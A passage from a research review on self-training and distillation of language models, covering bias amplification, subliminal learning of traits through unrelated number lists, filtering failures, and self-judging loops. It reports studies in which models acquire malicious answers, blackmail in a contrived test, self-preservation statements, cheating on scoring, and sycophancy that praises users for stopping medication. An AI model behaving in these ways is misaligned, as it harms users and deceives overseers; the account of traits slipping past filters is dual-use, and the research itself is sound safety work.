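When imitation did strengthen a trait, the text usually became incoherent. The model with the strongest "lucky" trait scored near the maximum by writing almost nothing but lucky emojis. Models that expressed hopelessness repeated apologies or echoed the user's question. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural deterrent, since nobody would deploy such a model or be misled by it for long.

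Loss of coherence does not reliably limit how far a harmful trait grows. Strongly sycophantic models fell into repetitive templates of praise but remained fluent, and they praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Continued preference training also left coherence scores high in most runs, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth round. In those runs, the number of continuations to which the model assigned appreciable probability rose along with the trait, which suggests that the model expressed the trait in more varied ways instead of collapsing into one stock phrase. Coherence and variety both dropped sharply only in the most aggressive settings, which used many preference pairs and a low $\beta$.

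Developers could also accidentally weaken what limits these traits. Many filter generated text for quality before training on it, which would remove the emojis and the repeated apologies but keep a fluent answer that flatters the user. None of these experiments used such a filter, so its effect on the traits is unknown.

### What a fading trait returns to

Harmful traits can fade under self-distillation, but so can hopelessness and bliss, and a good trait implanted with the same few examples presumably would too. The fading therefore does not show that self-distillation corrects values, since the training has no information about which traits are good. Each time training restarts from the original model, it begins with that model's behaviour, and any behaviour not conveyed by the generated text stays as it was.

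Sycophancy shows the difference between an implanted trait and one the original model already had. The original models scored about 20 for it before anything was implanted. If a seeded model scores 60 and the implanted trait then fades completely, its last successor scores about 20 again. Nothing in the procedure pushes the score lower, because each successor starts from the original model's weights and reverts towards that model's behaviour when it imitates imperfectly. There is therefore no reason to expect sycophancy to fall in a chain that begins from the original model without seeding.

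The Bayesian theory of long chains also predicts that they return to the original model, including any tendencies it already had. Roe and colleagues seeded every model before starting its chain, so they did not directly test whether such tendencies survive.

Removing a quirk already in the starting model requires training data without the quirk. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how much of this data different methods need. They used survey questions on which, for example, most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They first trained eleven copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on different mixtures of the two sides' answers. The resulting models' answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic.

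A second round of imitation training on a roughly even mixture of examples from both sides brought every copy back to balance. Preference training on an even mixture left the models close to where they had started, and balancing an extreme model took a clear majority of examples from the opposing side. A developer who wants to undo a bias by preference training therefore has to know its direction and roughly its size. In both cases, the correcting answers came from people, not from the model itself.

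### Political bias in GPT-2

The best-known evidence that biases grow comes from *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote every article, 64 tokens at a time, and the next model trained on the rewritten articles. A separate classifier judged the political leaning of each round's articles for ten rounds.

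Before GPT-2 was fine-tuned, the classifier labelled 46.8% of its articles right-leaning, 47.9% centrist and almost none left-leaning. After it was trained on the balanced human articles, the right-leaning share was 53.7%. That share rose to 67.6% by the sixth round of training on generated text and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35%, so most of the increase came from a drop in left-leaning articles.

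Much of this could be because Wang and colleagues generated text deterministically, so that the same prompt always gives the same continuation, usually by choosing the most likely token at each step. A model that is slightly more likely to write "illegal immigrants" than "undocumented immigrants" will then always write "illegal immigrants", and the alternative will be missing from the next model's training data. Random sampling would have kept both in roughly their original proportions.

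A simulation in the same paper supports this reading. When each model simply fitted a large sample from its predecessor, the distribution stayed stable over ten rounds. It drifted only when the researchers gave extra weight to values that were already likely under the current model, so copying alone did not strengthen the bias.

The articles also deteriorated badly. By the tenth round, some consisted largely of the words "the president" repeated, and it is hard to know what a political classifier measures in such text. Wang and colleagues argue that the bias and the deterioration have separate causes, because the parts of the network associated with each hardly overlap. Of 9,216 neurons, changes in 3,243 correlated with changes in bias, 1,033 with changes in quality, and 389 with both. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap fits the view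 that the two processes are unrelated but does not show that they use separate neurons.

When the researchers mixed real data, 10% of the original articles, into every round, the text remained coherent and only 41.9% of articles were right-leaning at the end, a smaller share than before any fine-tuning. When they kept all earlier data instead, 42.7% were right-leaning.

A second experiment used the same remedy, including real articles in each round, and the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. All the real articles were centrist, and training on them should make a model more centrist, so the rise partly reflects the data rather than a failure of the remedy. Wang and colleagues note that keeping real data reinforces any bias the data contain.

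### When a judge chooses

In the remaining studies, a person or a model selects which outputs the next model should resemble. In Ren and colleagues' length experiment, for example, Llama 2 learned to prefer the answers that another model had judged most helpful. Its answers became much longer than those of a model trained on human preferences without repeated rounds. They also won more comparisons for helpfulness, the quality the judge had been asked to assess. When the researchers told the judge to insist on very short answers, helpfulness fell sharply.

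Training on a judge's choices can strengthen a trait even if the judge rates that trait negatively. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model whose good answers mentioned "AI" and whose poor answers did not. They had GPT-4.1 rank the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained the model on its choices. The share of answers mentioning AI rose from 19% to 100%, both with DPO and with reinforcement learning from a reward model.

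When GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers that differed in little else, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But in 41% of the training pairs, the chosen answer mentioned AI and the rejected one did not, while the reverse occurred in 0.1%. The imbalance was similar in a check with human raters, at 36% against 1.3%. A comparison records which answer was better but not why, so training favored the word along with the quality that accompanied it.

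Hahm and colleagues then varied how strongly mentions of AI correlated with answer quality. Without changing the model's weights, they had a reward model pick the best of several answers. When the correlation was weak, picking from 16 answers instead of taking the first raised the share mentioning AI from 11% to 33%, but when there was no correlation, the share did not rise. Sexist claims, praise for particular brands and statements of self-preservation also became more common when the researchers tied them to quality.

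Repeating the procedure eventually weakened the effect. In each repetition, the researchers added comparisons between the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model on all the data, and started again from the initial model. After the first repetition, nearly every answer mentioned AI. Both answers in a new pair therefore usually contained the word, so comparing them could not show whether it made an answer better. By the fifth repetition, the reward model rewarded the word much less and the bias grew far more slowly. The quality of the answers also improved more slowly, because the model had learned to produce good answers and mentions of AI together.

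The connection between bias and quality was artificial here, and the researchers leave open whether ordinary training produces anything as strong. Bias also grew in two models without that connection, from 10% to 21% and from 11% to 15%, after training with a reward model that had learned from the biased comparisons. Bias can thus spread from one model to another through preference data, though much more weakly.

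### Do the methods explain the disagreement?

Differences in method explain much of why bias grew in some studies but not in others. Roe and colleagues found that quirks persisted or faded when each model imitated an unselected set of its predecessor's answers. In the studies where bias grew, something besides copying favoured one kind of output in every round. This was probably the deterministic choice of text in the GPT-2 study, the judge's preference in the length experiment, and the link between the word and quality in *Alignment Tampering*. The continued preference experiments by Roe and colleagues had a built-in preference for newer answers.

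The traits also had different origins. GPT-2 already had a right-leaning political bias when its chain began, and Llama 2 had presumably learned from human text and ratings that long answers look helpful. The implanted traits came from a few dozen examples, and each fresh start erased them from the weights. Nobody has run a natural bias and an implanted one through the same chain, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement this difference explains.

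Some results do not fit the explanation. Hopelessness strengthened in most reruns under plain imitation. Liu and colleagues found that after a single round of imitation, a model trained on a mixture of opinions that favoured one side took that side even more often than the mixture did, at least on questions that the training covered. This held when they used the model's full probabilities instead of its top answer, so choosing the most likely answer was not the whole cause. If every round did this, a modest majority would soon become unanimous, but the open-ended answers in Roe and colleagues' study showed no such trend with larger data sets. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models reasoned before choosing an answer, which suggests that the form of the answer matters.

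The language changes that Guo and colleagues observed, such as the loss of irregular verbs, also happened without any selection. They argue that using 50,000 passages per round slowed the growth of bias without stopping it. Roe and colleagues' imitation runs used at most about a thousand examples per round, and their 15-point threshold could miss a drift that slow. It would also be hard to detect with twelve questions and an inexpensive judge.

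It is uncertain how far the mostly reassuring results extend to commercial models. The researchers tested only Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, used only answers to single questions, and trained only a small set of added weights in each model. They chose open-ended questions in which the traits could easily appear, which they say makes strengthening more likely. With larger and more varied data, models would presumably imitate more faithfully, so the traits would be more likely to persist. A developer with that much data might also run preference training for far longer than a few rounds of 160 pairs.

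### Users in the loop

Repeated preference training at a real company would draw on users whose opinions the model has already influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this creates an echo chamber in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn from people who have become more convinced of them. This could reduce the diversity of ideas and make false beliefs permanent.

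They tested the idea with simulated groups of language models and with records of how people used GPT models. In the records, diversity dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed low. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but a new version changes many things at once, including who uses the model and for what, so the timing alone cannot establish the cause.

If the hypothesis is right, user feedback is a poor outside check on the beliefs that the model has helped to spread. Restarting from the original weights would remove what the model had learned since, but users would keep their new opinions, and the next model would learn those opinions from their ratings. Roe and colleagues recommend that companies track undesirable traits that are likely to earn high ratings, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. To notice a gradual rise in these traits, a company would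 need to compare each new model with a fixed early version, using judges whose standards have not shifted along with the users'.

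## Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer who can see flattery in the training text can try to remove it, but in subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from text with no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 in a paper that *Nature* later published.

### Owls and numbers

In one well-known experiment, researchers instruct or fine-tune a language model to like owls. They give this teacher short lists of numbers to continue and discard any output that refers to the trait. They then fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tends to answer "owl".

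Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes teacher models that gave malicious answers. Student models trained on their number lists became more likely to give dangerous answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filter missed meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the lists cannot match them to the traits better than chance. The effect also appeared only when teacher and student were very similar networks, such as two fine-tuned versions of one model, whereas a reference with an ordinary meaning should have passed the trait to any capable student.

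### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about two models that start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step, $\Delta_T$, which lowers some loss, for example by making it like owls more. On the inputs that the student will later train on, this step changes the outputs by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. The student still has the old outputs. If it takes one step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, with learning rate $\alpha$, its weights move by

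$$\Delta_S=\alpha J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,$$

and the overlap between the two steps is

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\alpha\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

The teacher's step follows the direction that lowers its loss fastest, so a student's step that overlaps with it also lowers the student's loss on the teacher's objective. This holds whatever the inputs are about. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's step left its outputs on those inputs unchanged, in which case the student has nothing to imitate.

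Suppose a toy model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero. Its preference for owls is $a+b$, and its tendency to write the number 7 is $3a-b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both weights to 0.1, so both scores rise to 0.2. A student that makes the smallest change needed to match the teacher's score for 7 ends up at $a=0.06$ and $b=-0.02$. Its preference for owls is now 0.04, a fifth of the teacher's, although it trained only on sevens. In a student with a different layout, where the preference for owls is $b-a$, the same change would lower that preference to −0.08.

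The proof assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights and that each takes one small training step. It guarantees nothing about later steps, when the student's weights have moved, as Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They tested longer training on a small network for handwritten digits, which had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student, starting from the same weights, learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% by chance.

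On 78% of the training steps, the student's update pointed at least slightly in a direction that improves digit recognition, though the average cosine with that direction was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from every update, accuracy fell to chance, but the student copied the three outputs as well as before. A very small component of each update can therefore have a large effect if its direction is consistent, just as coherent errors add up in majority-vote training.

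*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of network. When the network has few extra outputs, only a few directions of the teacher's learning can reach the student. Random noise carries more of that learning than real images do, because it has no particular subject and so activates every part of the network instead of a few.

### Self-distillation as the extreme case

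In self-distillation with a fresh start, the student begins from the teacher's initial weights, so it meets the shared-start assumption exactly. A developer could delete every visible sign of a quirk from the teacher's text and still pass the quirk on. With continued training, the student starts from the teacher's trained weights, so it already has the quirk even if the text carries no trace of it. The theorem does not cover born-again networks, because they begin from new random weights.

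Training on harmless text may even make a model less safe. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly trained a safe model on its own answers to harmless prompts, with approving feedback. On a test of compliance with harmful requests, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4's score rose from 4% to 18%, while Qwen3-14B showed no significant change. The researchers selected the prompts with the help of an already misaligned copy of the model, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would happen by accident.

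### A direction in the model's activity

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how numbers can carry a liking for cats. They recorded a model's internal activity, the values it computes while processing each token, under the instruction "You love cats" and again under a neutral instruction. The average difference is a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to the activity to change the model's behaviour.

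Adding the vector to a teacher that had no instruction about cats made its number lists pass on the trait. When the teacher kept the instruction but the vector was removed, its lists passed on almost none of the trait. Training a student on the original lists shifted its activity in much the same direction as the vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait.

In this account, the vector makes the model talk about cats. It also changes the model's choice of numbers in ways that depend on that model's internal layout. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the number pattern. A student with the same layout can reproduce the pattern by learning the vector, which also makes the student talk about cats.

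The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally picked up a preference for an animal if its vector strongly changed the original model's preferences. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor the training had an effect. But adding the vector to one of the models did not fully reproduce the effect of training, so the vector is only part of the explanation.

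Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tracked a similar direction through training. A single list's fit with the teacher's preference was only weakly correlated with its immediate effect on the student (0.05 to 0.27). When the researchers trained students on groups of lists for 200 steps, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.85. Penalising movement along the direction cut malicious answers from 29.6% to 6.5%, but developers can use this defence only against a trait they already suspect.

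A student's traits can differ from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits, sometimes more strongly than the original, so a quirk could change over several rounds of distillation. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that the usual experiments cannot distinguish whether the student of an owl-loving teacher has learned to like owls or only to mention them.

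### Disagreement about what is necessary

Several of these studies treat a starting point shared by teacher and student as essential. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network that scrambles its preference into numbers. In this comparison, only a student with the same internal structures could recover the preference from those numbers.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) contradicts this. The researchers used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, which come in versions that differ in one respect at a time. For each kind of teacher-student pair, they trained many students on number lists, along with controls whose teachers had no preference. The table shows how many students named the teacher's preferred animal with a higher probability than every control did, and the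 median gain among those students in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
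| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so none of the shared properties is strictly necessary for transfer. But the effect is much weaker between different models, and the medians overstate it because they exclude students that failed to beat the controls. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language.

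The theorem still holds, because it gives one condition under which transfer happens and does not rule out others. Its "shared start" refers to the weights just before the teacher acquires the trait, which only the same-model pairs share. This is narrower than the same initial weights in the table, because two Pythia models that began pretraining with identical weights but were trained on the data in a different order have different weights by that point.

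Similar training may also produce partly similar internal structures in separate models, which would explain the weak transfer between them. This also fits the same study's finding that transfer through number lists in Pythia was weak early in pretraining and then rose sharply, even though the early teachers had already learned the preference almost perfectly.

The studies also disagree about the method of training and about what in the lists carries the trait.

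| Proposed requirement | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| An optimizer that scales each weight's step separately | Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent failed | Tang and colleagues made it work with a much higher learning rate |
| Training only a small set of added weights | Blank and colleagues saw no transfer in three models when all weights were trained | Tang and colleagues saw transfer in a small Pythia model |
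| The order of the numbers | Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers sharply reduced transfer | Tang and colleagues replaced them with random numbers of matching frequency and kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo |

Some of this may be due to the models. Blank and colleagues used chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, while most of the detailed Pythia experiments used a 160-million-parameter model with no chat training. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They trained models on random numbers and changed the models' favourite animal just by choosing which numbers to leave out. The choice of numbers that worked differed between models, and even between training runs with different seeds.

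Distillation on probabilities can also pass on traits. When students wrote ordinary text and a teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The teacher assigns some probability to "bear" even where no bear appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving animal names out of them cut the transfer sharply, and almost eliminated it from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Much of this transfer is therefore fairly direct teaching that reading the text wouldn't reveal. The token-by-token methods with privileged information use the same kind of signal.

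### Filtering and replacing answers

Filtering also fails on ordinary text. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* studies two habits of Gemini models, doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The base version of Gemini 3 Flash acquired both when trained on 10,000 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on answers from other companies' models.

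Dropping the prompts that led to mentions of dates hardly reduced the date habit, and dropping those that led to role play hardly reduced the blackmail. Keeping these prompts, which made up only 5 to 7% of the set, but replacing the teacher's answers to them with another model's removed the habits. Without replacement answers to show it what to do instead, the student infers how to respond from the rest of the teacher's answers.

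*Open distillation of hereditary traits* found a similar pattern between models from different companies. After training on answers from a Qwen model that repeats Chinese state positions, a small Llama model denied about 35% of documented facts on sensitive topics, up from 1%. The researcher had removed the only four of the 20,000 training answers that touched on those topics. Adding 660 relevant questions with an honest model's answers brought the rate down to about 5%. Some traits did not transfer; for example, one Qwen student did not learn to blackmail from a teacher that blackmailed almost every time.

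Google DeepMind counts its result as evidence against subliminal learning, because the teacher and student had different initial weights. The later Pythia and OLMo results weaken that argument. But real answers also give a trait more ordinary ways to reach the student than number lists do. They may contain mild forms of a habit that the filter misses, or the student may infer a whole character from them. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) leaves the same question open for AI agents, whose training records still passed on misalignment after the researchers filtered out the harmful actions.

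### Distilling a trait away

Distillation could also leave a trait behind instead of passing it on. Redwood Research hopes for this because developers can choose training inputs more freely once they have built a strong model. To build it, they may have to use whatever training works, including tasks on which the model learns to cheat the scoring, and cheating might then lead to worse traits. Once the model has the skills, the developers can have it demonstrate them on any inputs they like, train it not to cheat on those inputs, and filter out the cases where it still does. A weaker or earlier model that they trust then learns from the remaining demonstrations.

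The filter doesn't have to be as reliable as one used in the original training, where the model would learn to get around it. Training a model to repeat the skills also takes far less compute than discovering them by reinforcement learning, so developers could try several versions. Redwood Research rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising and lists ways they could fail. The bad examples may be too subtle to catch. The selected text may contain enough information about the teacher for training to rebuild the same internal structure. Or training any capable model may tend to produce the trait, whatever the data.

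The second of these resembles subliminal learning. Redwood Research's central case, distilling back into the original base model, is the most favorable setting for subliminal learning because the student starts from the same weights the teacher had before it learned its traits.

The best experimental support for the hope that distillation removes errors comes from work in which the student starts from different weights than its teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied "unlearning", which trains a model to stop using an ability. The ability usually comes back after a little further training, so it must still be in the weights.

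Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two student models to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the outputs almost perfectly, so their behaviour was nearly identical. But when the researchers trained both students on Korean, the one that started from the bilingual weights learned it quickly, while the other was about as slow as the English-only model.

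In practice, no such clean model exists to copy, so Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with standard unlearning methods and distilled the result into a randomly initialised student. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than its suppressed teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without Korean. The method also worked for removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, though less well when the teacher's unwanted skills had been poorly suppressed.

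Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed weights $\theta$ instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ is its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to erase. Distillation then repairs the damage. Erasing more made the ability harder to recover but also made the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the computation. When a milder version was applied to weapons-related knowledge in a two-billion-parameter model, it slowed relearning, but general knowledge scores fell by about 5%.

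### Starting weights, inputs and outputs

The owl and Korean results are compatible because the two traits affect the models' outputs to different degrees. A teacher model's preference for owls alters the numbers it writes, even if no reader could notice. A model with suppressed Korean still has the ability in its weights, but that ability barely affects what it writes. The table combines the two results.

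| Student starts from | Trait alters the teacher's outputs | Trait does not alter them |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, without the trait | Can pass on, even through unrelated text | Should stay behind |
| Weights that contain the trait | Tends to remain | Remains, hidden |
| New random weights | Passes on if visible, with little hidden transfer | Stays behind |

The upper right entry follows from the theorem, since the student has nothing to imitate. The "little hidden transfer" at the lower left is also partly an inference. It fits the probability-based Pythia experiments, in which students taken from the first 2,000 of 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost nothing, even from teachers with a strong preference. Students taken from step 4,000 had begun to acquire the preference, so a student that starts from random weights but trains for a long time might become receptive during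 training.

The choice of inputs determines which traits affect the teacher's outputs. Redwood Research's plan needs inputs on which the skills appear but the trait is inactive. The number lists show that choosing an unrelated subject is not enough to keep the trait inactive. Lee and colleagues included the subject itself, Korean text, in their students' training, but the teacher had first learned to give useless predictions for it.

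Good behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models made misaligned by narrow fine-tuning returned almost to normal when the original model taught them, while misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment only partly. The researchers suggest that earlier safety training made the models easier to restore than to corrupt. If so, the difference would come from those models' training and not from distillation in general.

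The unlearning results may also overstate how well the method would remove values, because Lee and colleagues removed abilities. A student needs a great deal of information to learn Korean, and faint patterns in English text could hardly supply it. To pick up a preference, the student may need only a shift along one direction that its network already has.

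## Self-improvement with a check on the outputs

Most self-improvement schemes for language models select or correct the model's outputs before training on them, so errors are less likely than right answers to reach the next model. The no-information argument no longer applies if the selection comes from outside the model. If the model does the selecting, the benefit depends on whether it can detect mistakes that it could not avoid making.

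### One round of the loop

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the usual pattern as generating, verifying and training. For programming problems that come with tests, a round goes like this:

1. The model writes many solutions to each problem, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program runs every solution on the tests and discards those that fail.
3. The developer trains the model on the solutions that remain.
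4. The trained model writes the solutions for the next round.

The check can also give some answers more weight instead of discarding any. In Liao and colleagues' method, a second language model turns the calculations in each attempt into a short Python program, an interpreter runs it, and attempts that the program confirms get extra votes.

The interpreter runs calculations correctly, but a language model still chooses which calculations to run. If a car drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h, its average speed is 48 km/h, because it spends more time on the slower leg. A common mistake is to average the two speeds and answer 50. A program that follows this reasoning computes (60 + 40)/2 and also returns 50. Running code therefore catches calculation errors more reliably than it catches a wrong method.

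### The gap between judging and generating

Letting a model select its own training data relies on the hope that judging answers is easier than generating them, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. Song and colleagues call the benefit of selection the generation-verification gap, which is the average quality of the model's answers after selection minus their average quality before. Shafayat and colleagues use a similar definition that also counts majority voting as selection.

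For a judge that simply accepts or rejects, the gap is easy to calculate. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $a$ the probability that the judge accepts a right answer, and $b$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The share of errors among accepted answers, $e'$, satisfies

$$\frac{e'}{1-e'}=\frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{e}{1-e}.$$

Selection helps if $b$ is smaller than $a$, does nothing if they are equal, and does harm if $b$ is larger.

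Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers wrong, and its judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, the judge keeps 665 of the 700 right ones and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so 60 of the 725 accepted answers are wrong. A student that reproduces the accepted answers faithfully will be wrong about 8% of the time instead of 30%.

The value of $b$ has to be measured on the errors this model makes, because a judge may catch nearly every mistake of a weaker model and still miss most of its own. Suppose the 1,000 answers are attempts at the average-speed problem. Of the 300 wrong ones, 200 are assorted arithmetic slips and 100 are the answer 50. The judge still accepts only 20% of the slips, but it rates averaging the speeds as plausible and accepts 95% of the 50s. The table shows the answers over three rounds, assuming each student reproduces its training data exactly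 and the judge stays the same.

| Round | Right | Arithmetic slips | Misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 5.0% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 1.1% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 0.2% | 12.5% |

The data starts with one misconceived answer for every seven right ones, and that ratio never changes. As the slips disappear, the misconception's share of the data rises. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would see steady improvement. If all 300 errors had come from the misconception, selection would have left the error rate at 30%.

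Even this assumes too accurate a judge, because one that consistently averaged the speeds would also reject the correct answer, 48. If it accepted only 20% of the correct answers, the misconception would grow from 10% to 35% of the data in one round.

Song and colleagues had models write 128 answers to each question and score them, then measured how much selecting among the answers improved accuracy. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 9% of four-by-four sudoku puzzles, and selection added 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, although checking such a small grid takes little skill. On factual questions, selection changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size, as one would expect if recognising a fact and recalling it draw on the same knowledge.

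Song and colleagues also ran the whole loop repeatedly on school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts also fell. They suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and so settled on wrong ones. The table shows that most errors left after a few rounds are ones the judge accepts, which is another reason for the gap to close.

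A different way of judging answers can catch some of the remaining errors. For the 72-billion-parameter model, three self-checking methods each gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

### How independent is the check?

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training without constant human feedback, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. The table ranks the common checks by how independent they usually are of the model being trained.

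| Check | What it adds from outside | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers and program tests | Logic, or the results of running code | A theorem that states the wrong thing, or a case nobody tested |
| Real data | Measurements, or text by people | Errors in the data themselves |
| People | Their own knowledge and values | Errors that look right to people, including those the model learned from them |
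| Other models | Different training | Misconceptions common to many models |
| The model itself | Nothing, though it may reason for longer | Its own misconceptions |

The order can change with the details. For example, tests that the model writes itself belong near the bottom, because a misunderstanding of the task can affect both the program and the tests.

A check can also remove many errors over repeated rounds without being very accurate, if its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A careless human reviewer might accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, whatever caused the error. The first round lowers the error rate only from 30% to 24%, a much smaller drop than with the model's own judge. But after five rounds the rate is 9%, while with the model's judge, which shares its misconception, it never falls below 12.5%.

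### Models that judge their own work

In self-refinement, a model criticises and rewrites its own text, keeping the new version if it scores that version higher. Its weights do not change. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on Yoruba-to-English translations, scored for quality from −25 to 0. A human rater scored 50 translations by each model before refinement and after ten rounds. GPT-4 overrated its translations by an average of 8.1 points before refinement and 14.6 points after ten rounds. For Gemini, the figure rose from 9.6 to 17.6. The translations became more fluent but not measurably more accurate.

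One sentence GPT-4 translated was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". After two rewrites, it had changed "four rats without diabetes" to "four non-diabetic rats" and judged the sentence free of errors, but the human score was still −11. When a program that could see a correct translation told GPT-4 where the errors were, but not how to fix them, two rewrites raised the human score to −1. GPT-4 could evidently produce a nearly correct translation, but did not do so when it relied on its own judgement.

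Xu and colleagues also tested the selection step of self-training by having models translate each sentence up to 32 times and pick the version they rated highest. Llama 2 overrated a single translation by 8.8 points and the one it picked from 32 by 20.9. Any imperfect judge would show some increase, because the top score tends to go to an answer that the judge has overrated. Xu and colleagues did not train models on the selected translations, but a model trained on them would learn partly from the judge's mistakes.

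It is harder to tell whether models favour an answer because it is their own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions with known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were right. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this tendency.

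Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated these experiments and three others with a control. They replaced the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model, and the judge often favoured that one nearly as much. On one set of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 38% probability of being better, five points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. About half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Much of the apparent self-preference therefore comes from models' inability to judge problems they cannot solve.

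Some self-preference remains. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, every model tested as a judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, without being told who wrote it. The judges favoured answers from their own model family by about as much. The effect varies, and *UDA* (2025) found that some models underrate themselves.

The cause of a model's preference for its own outputs matters less in self-training, because all the candidates come from the same model and a general bias toward its own style gives none of them an advantage. The loop fails when the judge cannot distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the control experiment points to this weakness.

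### Using other models as judges

Even models from different developers share many of their errors, which limits how much it helps to have a different model do the judging. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by marking models' answers against a judge model's answers instead of the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because errors they shared with the judge counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they lost marks on questions that they got right and the judge got wrong.

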